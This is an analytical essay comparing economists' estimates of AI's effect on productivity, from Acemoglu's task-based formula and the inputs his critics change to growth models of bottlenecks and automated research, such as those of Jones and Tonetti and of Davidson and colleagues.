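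That threshold may rest on a misreading. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the work AI could do (none, up to 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% and all of it) and scored the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, so he dropped the 50–90% band and kept only tasks that AI could do almost entirely. When Arnon restores that band, the exposed share doubles to 40%.

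Replacing 20% with 40% in Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of about 1.3% over ten years. A strict threshold has some justification, since AI will save less on a task that still needs a person for a third of the work. But the 27% cost saving comes from experiments in which people still did much of the work, so it fits the middle band at least as well as it fits the tasks he kept.

The 23% comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, which compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages they would save on tasks like inspecting parts or checking images. Acemoglu applies the result to all AI for lack of a better source, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step". Doing so probably makes his estimate too low, because a factory that wants to inspect its products by camera may have to train a system on its own production line, while an office can subscribe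 to a chatbot that thousands of other firms also use.

Economists disagree about when the 23% applies. Acemoglu uses it as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel interpret the same study's figure as the share worth automating at current costs, and Arnon treats it as the share that firms will eventually automate. If Aghion and Bunel are right, the figure should rise as AI gets cheaper. Using Svanberg and colleagues' projections, they put the share after ten years at about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halve every year. Acemoglu replies that the cost of automating a task falls more slowly than the cost of chips, because firms also pay for programming and data. Assuming that costs fall by 10% a year, which he calls "quite aggressive", he gets a share of 30% and a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

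The 27% is the average from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer service staff at one company worked about 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with GitHub's Copilot wrote a simple web server 56% faster. He thought the task was too narrow and too well suited to the tool. Including it would raise the TFP gain to 0.89%.

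All three experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, some of it older than GPT-4. Acemoglu therefore assumes that AI will save about as much on each task in the early 2030s as it did then. He nevertheless calls 0.66% an upper bound, because he has also left out some reasons for delay. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. One estimate he cites is that this took at least 20 years for digital technology. The 0.66% figure is an upper bound only if these delays outweigh ten years of improvement in AI, and he doesn't compare the two.

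### What the estimate leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways. It can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks and products. His estimate counts only the first two. He leaves faster scientific research out of the model because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years.

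He gives three reasons for omitting new tasks and products. First, they are hard to measure, and the exposure studies don't cover them. Second, the AI industry is focused on automation and making money from personal data, so he expects few useful new tasks soon. Third, better outcomes may require new institutions and regulation. He accepts that new tasks were an important part of the gains from electricity and the internet, and thinks AI could bring much larger benefits if the industry changed direction.

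Some new tasks may also do harm. To illustrate, he uses an experiment in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others used it, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone they knew leave. Scaling this up to advertising, social media and cybersecurity, he suggests that AI could add 2% to measured GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%, though the TFP estimate includes neither effect.

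The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok criticises the working paper for these omissions in "Contra Acemoglu on AI", an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objects mainly to the omission of the third channel, better machines for work that machines already do. Acemoglu sets it aside in one sentence, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated. Tabarrok replies that electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that were already mechanised, and brought some of the fastest growth in American history. He adds that the neural networks behind chatbots already help control robots, drive cars and detect card fraud.

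The published paper supports Acemoglu's sentence with a footnote noting that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. This shows that AI affects different workers from those whom robots displaced, but AI might still improve existing machines. If, for example, machines already perform tasks worth 40% of GDP and AI makes a tenth of that work 15% cheaper, then by Hulten's theorem TFP would rise by a further 0.6%, nearly doubling the estimate.

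Tabarrok is less persuasive on new tasks. He correctly says that Acemoglu ignores the good ones and quantifies only the bad ones, but he doesn't address Acemoglu's argument about where the industry is directing its effort. That argument is still a forecast about companies' behaviour, though, and could turn out wrong even if the technology doesn't change.

He also questions using results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make projections for a whole decade. He points out that a list of exposed occupations drawn up in 2018 would hardly have included graphic design and creative writing, which were near the top a few years later. He concludes that the paper would be "pretty good" under the title "Cost Savings From Extensive-Margin AI Automation". A reader who replied to the essay similarly called the focus on automation reasonable but criticised Acemoglu for not making clear how much his model leaves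 out.

### Other inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel's tenfold higher estimate from this formula is 0.68 points a year. They call it a median estimate, but they calculated it from one set of mid-range inputs, not a distribution. Their lowest inputs give 0.07 points and their highest give 1.24.

Aghion and Bunel differ most from Acemoglu on exposure, which they put at 60% and he puts at 20%. Their figure comes from a study that rates the abilities each job requires. They also cite two studies that rate tasks instead, which put the share at 18.5% and 19.9%. Using the abilities study triples their result, which accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP, but think the GDP share is likely to be similar.

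Their estimate of the cost saving is 40%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%, though it draws on the same three experiments he discusses. It is higher because they include the experiment on programmers and because, for customer service staff, they use the gain after a few months' practice, about 25%, instead of the 14% from the first month. For the share of tasks worth automating, they use 50%, which assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year.

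They made a second estimate without the formula. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They reason that if AI is like one of these technologies, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a while. This forecast is based on a prior about general-purpose technologies and uses no information about what AI can do. It is a little above their main estimate.

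Arnon starts with more exposure than Acemoglu, but his estimate ends up much closer to Acemoglu's, at a TFP gain of 1.5% by 2035. One reason is that he adds an adoption curve based on how personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread through workplaces, so only part of the gain arrives within ten years. The annual boost peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, and the total gain reaches 3.7% in 2075. He lets the labour cost saving grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, which partly answers the objection that Acemoglu assumes the technology doesn't improve. After adoption levels off, annual growth stays less than 0.04 percentage points above its old path, because the industries that use AI most were already growing faster and now make up more of the economy.

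*Miracle or Myth?*, the source of the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, changes more of the model's structure, replacing the single economy with many industries that buy from one another. If AI makes legal work cheaper, costs also fall for manufacturers that hire lawyers. The model also includes the drag on growth that Baumol described, which in this case comes from the industries that AI improves least. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) applies this approach to 65 American industries and estimates gains of up to 0.9 points a year.

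Estimates from this more elaborate model still depend heavily on its inputs. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a brief on related OECD work, gives ranges for labour productivity gains that depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. The gains are 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries like the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries like Italy and Japan. The assumed pace of adoption can therefore change the estimate by a factor of three or four.

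Anthropic's economists tried to measure the time saved in real use of its AI model, Claude. They matched conversations to tasks in the same occupational database and had Claude estimate how long a professional would take without help. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares the results with Acemoglu's inputs. The tasks cover 18–20% of wages, similar to Acemoglu's exposed share, but people seem to do them 9 to 12 times as fast with Claude. Anthropic estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. TIME reports the equivalent for TFP as 1.1 points, assuming a labour share of 60% and full adoption of AI within ten years.

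Adhikari attributes the whole gap to the speed-ups, but this overlooks the 23%. Anthropic applies no such discount, on the reasoning that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worthwhile. Removing the 23% from Acemoglu's formula, and changing nothing else, raises his result to 2.9% over ten years, or 0.29 points a year. Larger savings explain most of the rest. If work goes ten times as fast, it takes 90% less time, and 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.60 is 10.8% over ten years, close to Anthropic's 1.1 points a year. (By Adhikari's account, Anthropic multiplied by the logarithm of the speed-up. That would give more than twice as much with these inputs, so they can't be exactly the ones behind the published figure.)

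The measured savings are probably too high. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas experiments assign the tasks. Claude also estimates how long a person would have taken, so it is judging its own usefulness. The time spent in a conversation would leave out any checking afterwards. The result also depends on which tasks are counted. Anthropic includes only those with at least 200 observations, and without that cut-off the estimate would be around 5 points a year. When Anthropic allowed for failed tasks and for bottlenecks within jobs, its estimate fell from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 1.2. But the conversations date from late 2025 and the experiments from 2022–23, so part of the difference may be real progress.

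The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues can also be written in Acemoglu's terms, because TFP in their model stays close to the product of four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center lists. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and people use it for a fifth of the work within them, or 4% of all work, close to Acemoglu's 4.6%. TFP rises by 0.7% in six years, about what Acemoglu allows for ten. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of the work within them, and TFP rises by 13.4%. The four-input formula covers only TFP. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI, presumably in large part because firms install much more capital.

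The table compares the estimates. The cost savings for Korinek and colleagues are converted from logarithms, and the three values in their row are for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those AI is used for | Labour cost saving | TFP gain | Change to the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, all tasks alike | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years (0.07 points a year) | None; this is the original |
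| Acemoglu, easy and hard tasks | 20% | 23% | 27% easy, 7% hard | 0.53% in ten years (0.05 a year) | Two kinds of task |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 points a year | None |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 (at most 0.2 a year) | Adoption curve; changing mix of industries |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | Varies by activity | Depends on adoption rate | From studies of individual tasks | 0.25–0.6 points a year | Linked industries |
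| Anthropic's usage data, from Adhikari and TIME | 18–20% | No discount | About 90% of time | 1.1 points a year | None in the headline figure; bottlenecks in the adjusted one |
| Korinek and colleagues | 20 / 30 / 50% | 20 / 40 / 60% | 26 / 36 / 55% | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 points a year to 2030 | Extra capital, unemployment and some research |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Anthropic's headline figure, the two that keep the structure of Acemoglu's model, differ from his estimate by factors of about 10 and 17. The OECD rebuilt the model and got results four to nine times his. At least among these estimates, changing the inputs has affected the results more than changing the equations.

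### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53% depends on a distinction between *easy-to-learn* and *hard-to-learn* tasks. Easy-to-learn tasks have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Two of his examples are boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code. Hard-to-learn tasks lack these features. His main example is finding the cause of a persistent cough, which many conditions and past events could explain, and for which there is no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses.

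Tasks that are easy in this sense can still be difficult for people. Chess is hard to play well, but every game has a clear result, so a computer can practise until it beats anyone. On hard tasks, which lack a clear measure of success, an AI system has to learn by copying people, and it can't easily distinguish the best of them from the rest. Acemoglu therefore expects AI to do these tasks about as well as the average person and to produce small savings.

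To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu's research assistant labelled verbs and broader activities by hand, putting "compute", "draft" and "grade" under easy and "advise", "diagnose" and "care" under hard. They also labelled a sample of 500 tasks, then trained a program to classify the rest. The program put about 73% of exposed work, weighted by wages, in the easy group. Some of the results look doubtful, and Acemoglu himself says the program probably understates how hard it is to write academic papers on climate research.

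For hard tasks he assumes a labour cost saving of 7%, half of the 14% from the customer service study, because he expects most hard tasks to be more difficult for AI than answering customers. The easy tasks then contribute 0.48% to TFP and the hard ones about 0.05%.

Diagnosis has since become one of the better tests of the distinction. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science*, also described in its "Building Medical Superintelligence", in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system performed well above the average human level that Acemoglu predicted for such tasks.

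Simulated cases, however, supply much of what he says real practice lacks. Someone has already recorded the relevant facts and the right answer, so questions get usable replies and the grader knows who was correct. A real patient with a cough may forget a symptom, skip a test, or recover before anyone finds the cause. Journals also choose cases for their interest, so a high score on them does not show how often a system would raise false alarms among people with ordinary colds. Accuracy also does not translate directly into the cost saving used in the formula, since a clinic with better diagnoses might still need as many doctors.

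The study weakens the idea that diagnosis is inherently hard to learn. Acemoglu describes AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a mixed case. The problem is enormously complicated, but scientists can observe the right answer, and the system did better than people. If complexity matters less than having outcomes to learn from, hospitals could make diagnosis easier to learn by recording what eventually happened to their patients. A classification based on the verb in a job description can't capture such a change.

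The distinction between easy and hard tasks makes little difference to Acemoglu's estimate. If AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, the estimated productivity gain over ten years would rise from 0.53% to 0.66%. Progress on hard tasks would raise the estimate more if it let AI do some of the 80% of work that he counts as unexposed. If 60% of work were exposed instead of 20%, and his other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year gain would be about 2%.

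### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In June 2026, Acemoglu still estimated that AI would raise TFP by roughly 0.55% and that firms would profitably automate about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He also still thought that most research on AI and productivity focused on easy, well-defined tasks. Two months earlier, he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

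MIT News quotes him telling the Washington Post that AI progress accelerated at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, and that agentic models, which carry out multi-step tasks, are "certainly much better" at coding and other simple cognitive work. Those are mostly easy tasks by his own definition, so this is consistent with his distinction between easy and hard tasks. It is harder to reconcile with leaving his total estimate unchanged. Including the coding experiment he excluded as too narrow would by itself have raised the estimate to 0.89%, and better models should increase both the saving per task and the number of tasks worth automating.

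He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially all human tasks. He doubts that AGI is near. He called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, but suggested that the AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could therefore agree with him about its effect on productivity and disagree only about when it will arrive.

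## Growth models with bottlenecks and automated research

Hulten's theorem holds for small improvements, so Acemoglu's formula is little help in predicting what would happen if AI did half of all work, or all of it. Growth theorists have models for those cases, but the models allow almost any answer. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, find that standard theory is compatible with AI lowering the growth rate, raising it permanently, or making it rise without limit, which they call a Type I growth explosion and which Nordhaus modelled. It is even compatible with infinite output at a finite date, which they call a Type II explosion.

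In these models, AI's effect on growth depends mostly on whether people remain necessary for some tasks, and on whether automated research improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote two of the main models, similarly distinguishes AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

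### Bottlenecks in production

Take an economy that needs many equally important tasks and has L workers spread evenly across them. If yᵢ is the amount of task i and σ is again the elasticity between tasks, output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At the start every yᵢ equals L, so output is L too. Now suppose machines do a fraction β of the tasks for nothing, in unlimited amounts. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an unlimited yᵢ adds zero to the average. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1 − β). Output becomes

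Y = [(1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L·(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and machines take over half the tasks, output rises fourfold. It doubles because each remaining task has twice as many workers, and doubles again because half the tasks no longer limit output. Better machines would not raise output further, because the automated tasks are already done in unlimited quantity. In practice the gain would be smaller, because machines cost something to run.

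The table shows how many times output rises for other values.

| Share of tasks automated | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

As β approaches one, each additional percentage point of automation raises output more. Cutting people's share of tasks from 2% to 1% multiplies output by the same factor as cutting it from 100% to 50%. An economy can therefore grow steadily by automating a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, in which case output per worker grows at about x/(1 − σ). When β reaches one, the formula no longer applies because production doesn't need workers. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines.

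In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use a more cautious version of the formula. If a set of tasks now earns a share s of income, making the output of those tasks unlimited and free raises total output by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), assuming the workers and machines in all other tasks stay where they are. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, at a third of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

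That last figure is for an economy in which half of all labour, measured by pay, has stopped working. If the displaced workers instead take the remaining jobs and do them equally well, GDP rises by 48% with σ still at 0.3. If firms then keep investing until the capital stock has grown in proportion to output, GDP reaches 2.7 times its old level, which is the table's figure for automating half of all tasks. The real result could be well below this, because an office worker may make a poor electrician. Even so, GDP in this example depends more on what displaced workers do next than on how good the machines are.

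Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because of estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. That elasticity should be higher than σ, since firms can respond to a cheap machine by giving it new tasks as well as by using it more on its old ones. One review of the literature puts the mean at 0.3, and two recent studies give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became enormously cheaper, yet firms spend a smaller part of their income on it, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. (Nordhaus's estimates agree for computers since 2000 but not for software.)

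*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for caution about such evidence. A few developers make most of the investment in AI, so measured elasticities may describe those developers better than the firms that use their products. National accounts can also record rented cloud computing as a running cost instead of capital. And because firms take time to reorganise, early data will understate how far a new technology eventually replaces people. The paper's own estimates are consistent with bottlenecks, but also with firms that have not yet reorganised. The second explanation would leave much more room for later growth.

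Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, their model assumes that people and machines each stay equally good at any given task, and that the share of automated tasks rises at a pace set outside the model. Growth then comes from automating more tasks. Aghion and his co-authors emphasised that bottlenecks might limit growth, but also found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. They showed what was possible in theory, but did not calibrate the model to estimate which outcome to expect or when.

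### Growth once machines can do all essential work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, studies what happens as β reaches one. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, or computing resources. In the notation of Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, which restates the set-up, the amount of a task that gets done is

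X = L + Q/α

Here L is the number of people working on the task, Q is the compute working on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, it takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but that work does not limit growth.

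Doubling compute then doubles the amount of every essential task that gets done, so output becomes a weighted sum of compute and labour. In the long run, output grows as fast as compute, so if compute grows by 20% a year, the economy eventually does too. Growth is very fast by historical standards, but it accelerates only if compute growth does. Wages settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

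These results hold for any finite α, so they can be derived without calibration, but they don't include a date. A very large α only delays them, while an infinite α for an essential task would prevent them. Bara examines this case using Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are easy for people but hard for machines. If some essential physical work always requires people, labour keeps a positive share of income. In Bara's model, where physical and cognitive work each account for half of output, compute growing at 20% a year raises output by only about 10% a year.

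Even this result requires an elasticity of one between physical and cognitive work. With a lower elasticity, the fixed supply of physical work would cap output. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, but these dates seem to rest on a confusion of units. Bara gives the world's AI capacity as roughly 10²² operations a second, then enters the same number as operations a *year*. Correcting this alone would cut the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes a workforce of only 500,000, which makes the dates too early, so neither date is informative.

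### When research feeds on itself

Production can grow only so far by using existing ideas, and new ones seem to be getting harder to find. Economists often describe this with the equation

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

where Q is now the stock of ideas, R is research effort and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q·R^λ/Q^(1−φ). If φ is below one, a larger stock of ideas slows this growth, and effort has to keep rising to make up for it.

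Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, when the stock of ideas doubles, researchers need eight times the effort to keep it growing at the same rate. In the long run, ideas grow at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio, often written *r*, is the return to research. Here it is one-third, so effort has to grow by 3% a year for ideas to grow by 1%.

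Suppose AI does all the research and each new idea makes the AI better at it. If research effort is proportional to Q, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to Q^λ/Q^(1−φ), or Q^(λ+φ−1). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than 1 − φ, or equivalently if *r* is greater than one. Each improvement then adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and in the model Q reaches infinity at a finite date. If *r* is exactly one, growth is steady. If *r* is one-third, AI still gets better at research, but the difficulty of the problems increases faster, so growth slows toward zero.

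This loop alone would not cause an explosion if the economy-wide value of one-third applied to AI research. In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation but might not produce one alone. But AI research may have a higher return than research in general, and there are other loops, such as better technology raising output and some of the extra output paying for more research.

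The value of one-third is also debatable. Bloom and colleagues found that improving individual products at a constant rate took more and more research effort. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, gives another explanation for the same evidence. If a product gets harder to improve, entrepreneurs could replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. In that case, falling returns for each product would not imply falling returns for the whole economy.

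In models of that kind, more research per product can raise the growth rate permanently, so automating research could have a much larger effect. The post's author worries that the effective altruism community has relied too heavily on the view that growth needs ever more research effort, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, is also interested in AI and existential risk. If so, the community's forecasts have been shaped by a view from academic economics, even though the community is often contrasted with academic economists.

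### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which automation helps produce both goods and ideas. They first use American history to estimate how automation has worked so far. Firms switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the difference was at least 9.5 points. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth.

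To get these figures, they needed to know what share of tasks firms had automated in each decade. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated at various dates. By this measure, machines did about 33% of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. The rate in the computer industry was 4.2%.

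Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. In their robustness check, the minimum gap between machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 if the true automation rate was half the measured rate. Changing σ has less effect on the gap, which is 2.2 points with σ at 0.1 and 6.2 with σ at 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates have also changed between drafts. The gap across industries was 5 points or more in the January 2026 draft and 3 in the March draft. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk they gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

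For the future, they assume that new ideas make machines better quickly and people better slowly, by 0.5% a year. Research uses the same mix of goods and labour as everything else, so automating production automates research as well. Growth can then feed on itself in three steps. More research produces more ideas, ideas raise output, and a fixed part of the extra output pays for more research. The strength of the whole loop is

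Φ = [λ/(1 − φ)]·[θ_ℓ + s/(1 − s)·θ_k]

The first bracket is the return to research, one-third. In the second, θ_ℓ and θ_k measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines, and s is the long-run capital share, about 36%. The factor s/(1 − s) accounts for the extra machines that higher output pays for. If Φ is above one, each round of the feedback loop adds more than the last and growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate.

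They calibrate the model twice. If machines improve as they have across private business, Φ is 0.95. The formula then gives eventual growth of 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. In this simulation, which starts in 2020, growth begins at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people remain necessary for some tasks. Actual American growth has already differed from the simulation's first years. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* describes a version of this fast scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth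 reaches 13% by 2040.

Each calibration has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the business calibration, growth eventually explodes if machines do everything, and falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks. Yet the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so evidence from the next few decades might be of little use in predicting whether growth will explode.

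In the scenario where the human share approaches zero but never reaches it, growth accelerates for decades while capital's share of income stays near 37%. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, better machines lower capital's share, while automating more tasks raises it. These effects roughly cancel here, so Nordhaus's capital-share test would not detect the acceleration.

The business calibration is just short of explosive growth. If the long-run capital share were 38% instead of 36%, with nothing else changed, Φ would be just above one. The measured share was already 42% in 2023. But growth would not change suddenly when Φ passed one. In a simplified version of the model, the time to infinite income is 1/[(Φ − 1)·g], where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 1.01 and g at 2%, this is 5,000 years. For the computer calibration, the formula gives 23 years and the full simulation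 gives about 40. The size of Φ can therefore matter much more than whether a model counts as "explosive".

A permanent bottleneck doesn't rule out a period of explosive growth either. The elasticity σ and the share of tasks left to humans determine how high output can go, but the speed of automation determines how fast it gets there. With σ at 0.3, the bottleneck formula implies that reducing the human share of tasks from 19%, the estimate for 2023, to 3% would raise output at least 14-fold. If this took a century, growth from automation would average 2.7% a year. If it took ten years, growth would average 30% a year and then slow sharply.

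Jones (2026) makes a less technical case for the same view in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, his term for bottlenecks, so the large gains will arrive late. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Yet in the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He also thinks weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone using AI to attack a financial system or a virology laboratory has to break only one link.

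### A network of research fields

Jones and Tonetti treat all knowledge as one stock, Q, while Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek divide it among research fields that affect one another. In their model, two loops can offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. Progress in one field speeds up research in others (the technological loop), and higher output funds more research (the economic loop). Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

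A simplified example with two fields shows how the technological loop can work even if neither field could explode alone. AI does all software research, and its research capacity depends on the quality of both the software and the chips it runs on. AI does only a fraction *f* of chip research, and chip research responds to better AI in that proportion. If g_S and g_C are the growth rates of software and chip quality, and r_S and r_C are the returns to research in each field, steady growth requires

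g_S = r_S·(g_S + g_C)

g_C = f·r_C·(g_S + g_C)

Adding the equations shows that both can hold only if r_S + f·r_C equals one. If the sum is higher, growth accelerates. Suppose, for illustration, that the return is 0.95 in software (r_S) and 2 in chips (r_C). Software research alone would fall just short of one. But if AI also does 5% of chip research, the sum is 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, and growth accelerates.

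This helps to explain how 5% automation outside software could be enough to produce a singularity within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress. With that 5%, AI also contributes to other fields, where improving it can have large effects even if people still do most of the research. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there.

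Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks within research, and conclude that these do not prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of the speed required. Suppose the research capacity of AI doubles every year. For total research effort to keep up, the contribution from tasks that people still do must double too. With a fixed number of researchers, that can happen only if they concentrate on fewer tasks. By the formula, the share of tasks left to people has to fall each year to 2^(−(1−σ)) times its previous level. If σ is 0.3, 38% of the remaining human tasks must be automated every year. After six years, people would be doing about 5% of the tasks they did at the start.

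### Where the two models differ

Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically advanced at 1.7% a year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. At the same σ of 0.3, keeping up with research capacity that doubles every year would require a rate of 38%, which is nine times the rate in the computer industry and 22 times the rate in private business. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the required rate only to 29%, still seven times the rate in the computer industry. In this comparison, the disagreement over the speed of automation is much larger than any likely disagreement over the elasticity.

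In Jones and Tonetti's own model, a low elasticity does not rule out an explosion, since the computer calibration reaches infinite income before 2060 with σ at 0.3. They also give a shortcut for calculating Φ from the automation rate and σ. Increasing σ to 0.5 in the business calibration raises Φ from about 1 to 1.3, which puts infinite income roughly 170 years away by the simplified formula. Keeping σ at 0.3 but using the computer industry's automation rate raises Φ to about 2 and brings the date within decades. An elasticity close to one would change this, but Jones and Tonetti's evidence supports values well below one.

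The blogger Bayesian Investor found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but expects AI to automate work earlier than Jones allows for, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Past rates of automation may be a poor guide, because engineers usually had to build a new machine for each new task, whereas one improvement to an AI model can make it better at thousands of tasks at once. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti give examples such as running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night. Research has similar tasks, such as physical experiments and clinical trials that take years.

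The models also differ in how progress in one field reaches the rest of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same goods and labour as all other production, so a shortage of electricians or nurses slows discovery as much as everything else. The model has no separate software research, so software research cannot advance faster than other research. In Davidson and colleagues' network model it can, and progress in software then spreads through the network. Jones and Tonetti's dates are probably too late if AI automates research well before most other work, while the network model's dates are likely to be too early if better software does little for energy, medicine or manufacturing.

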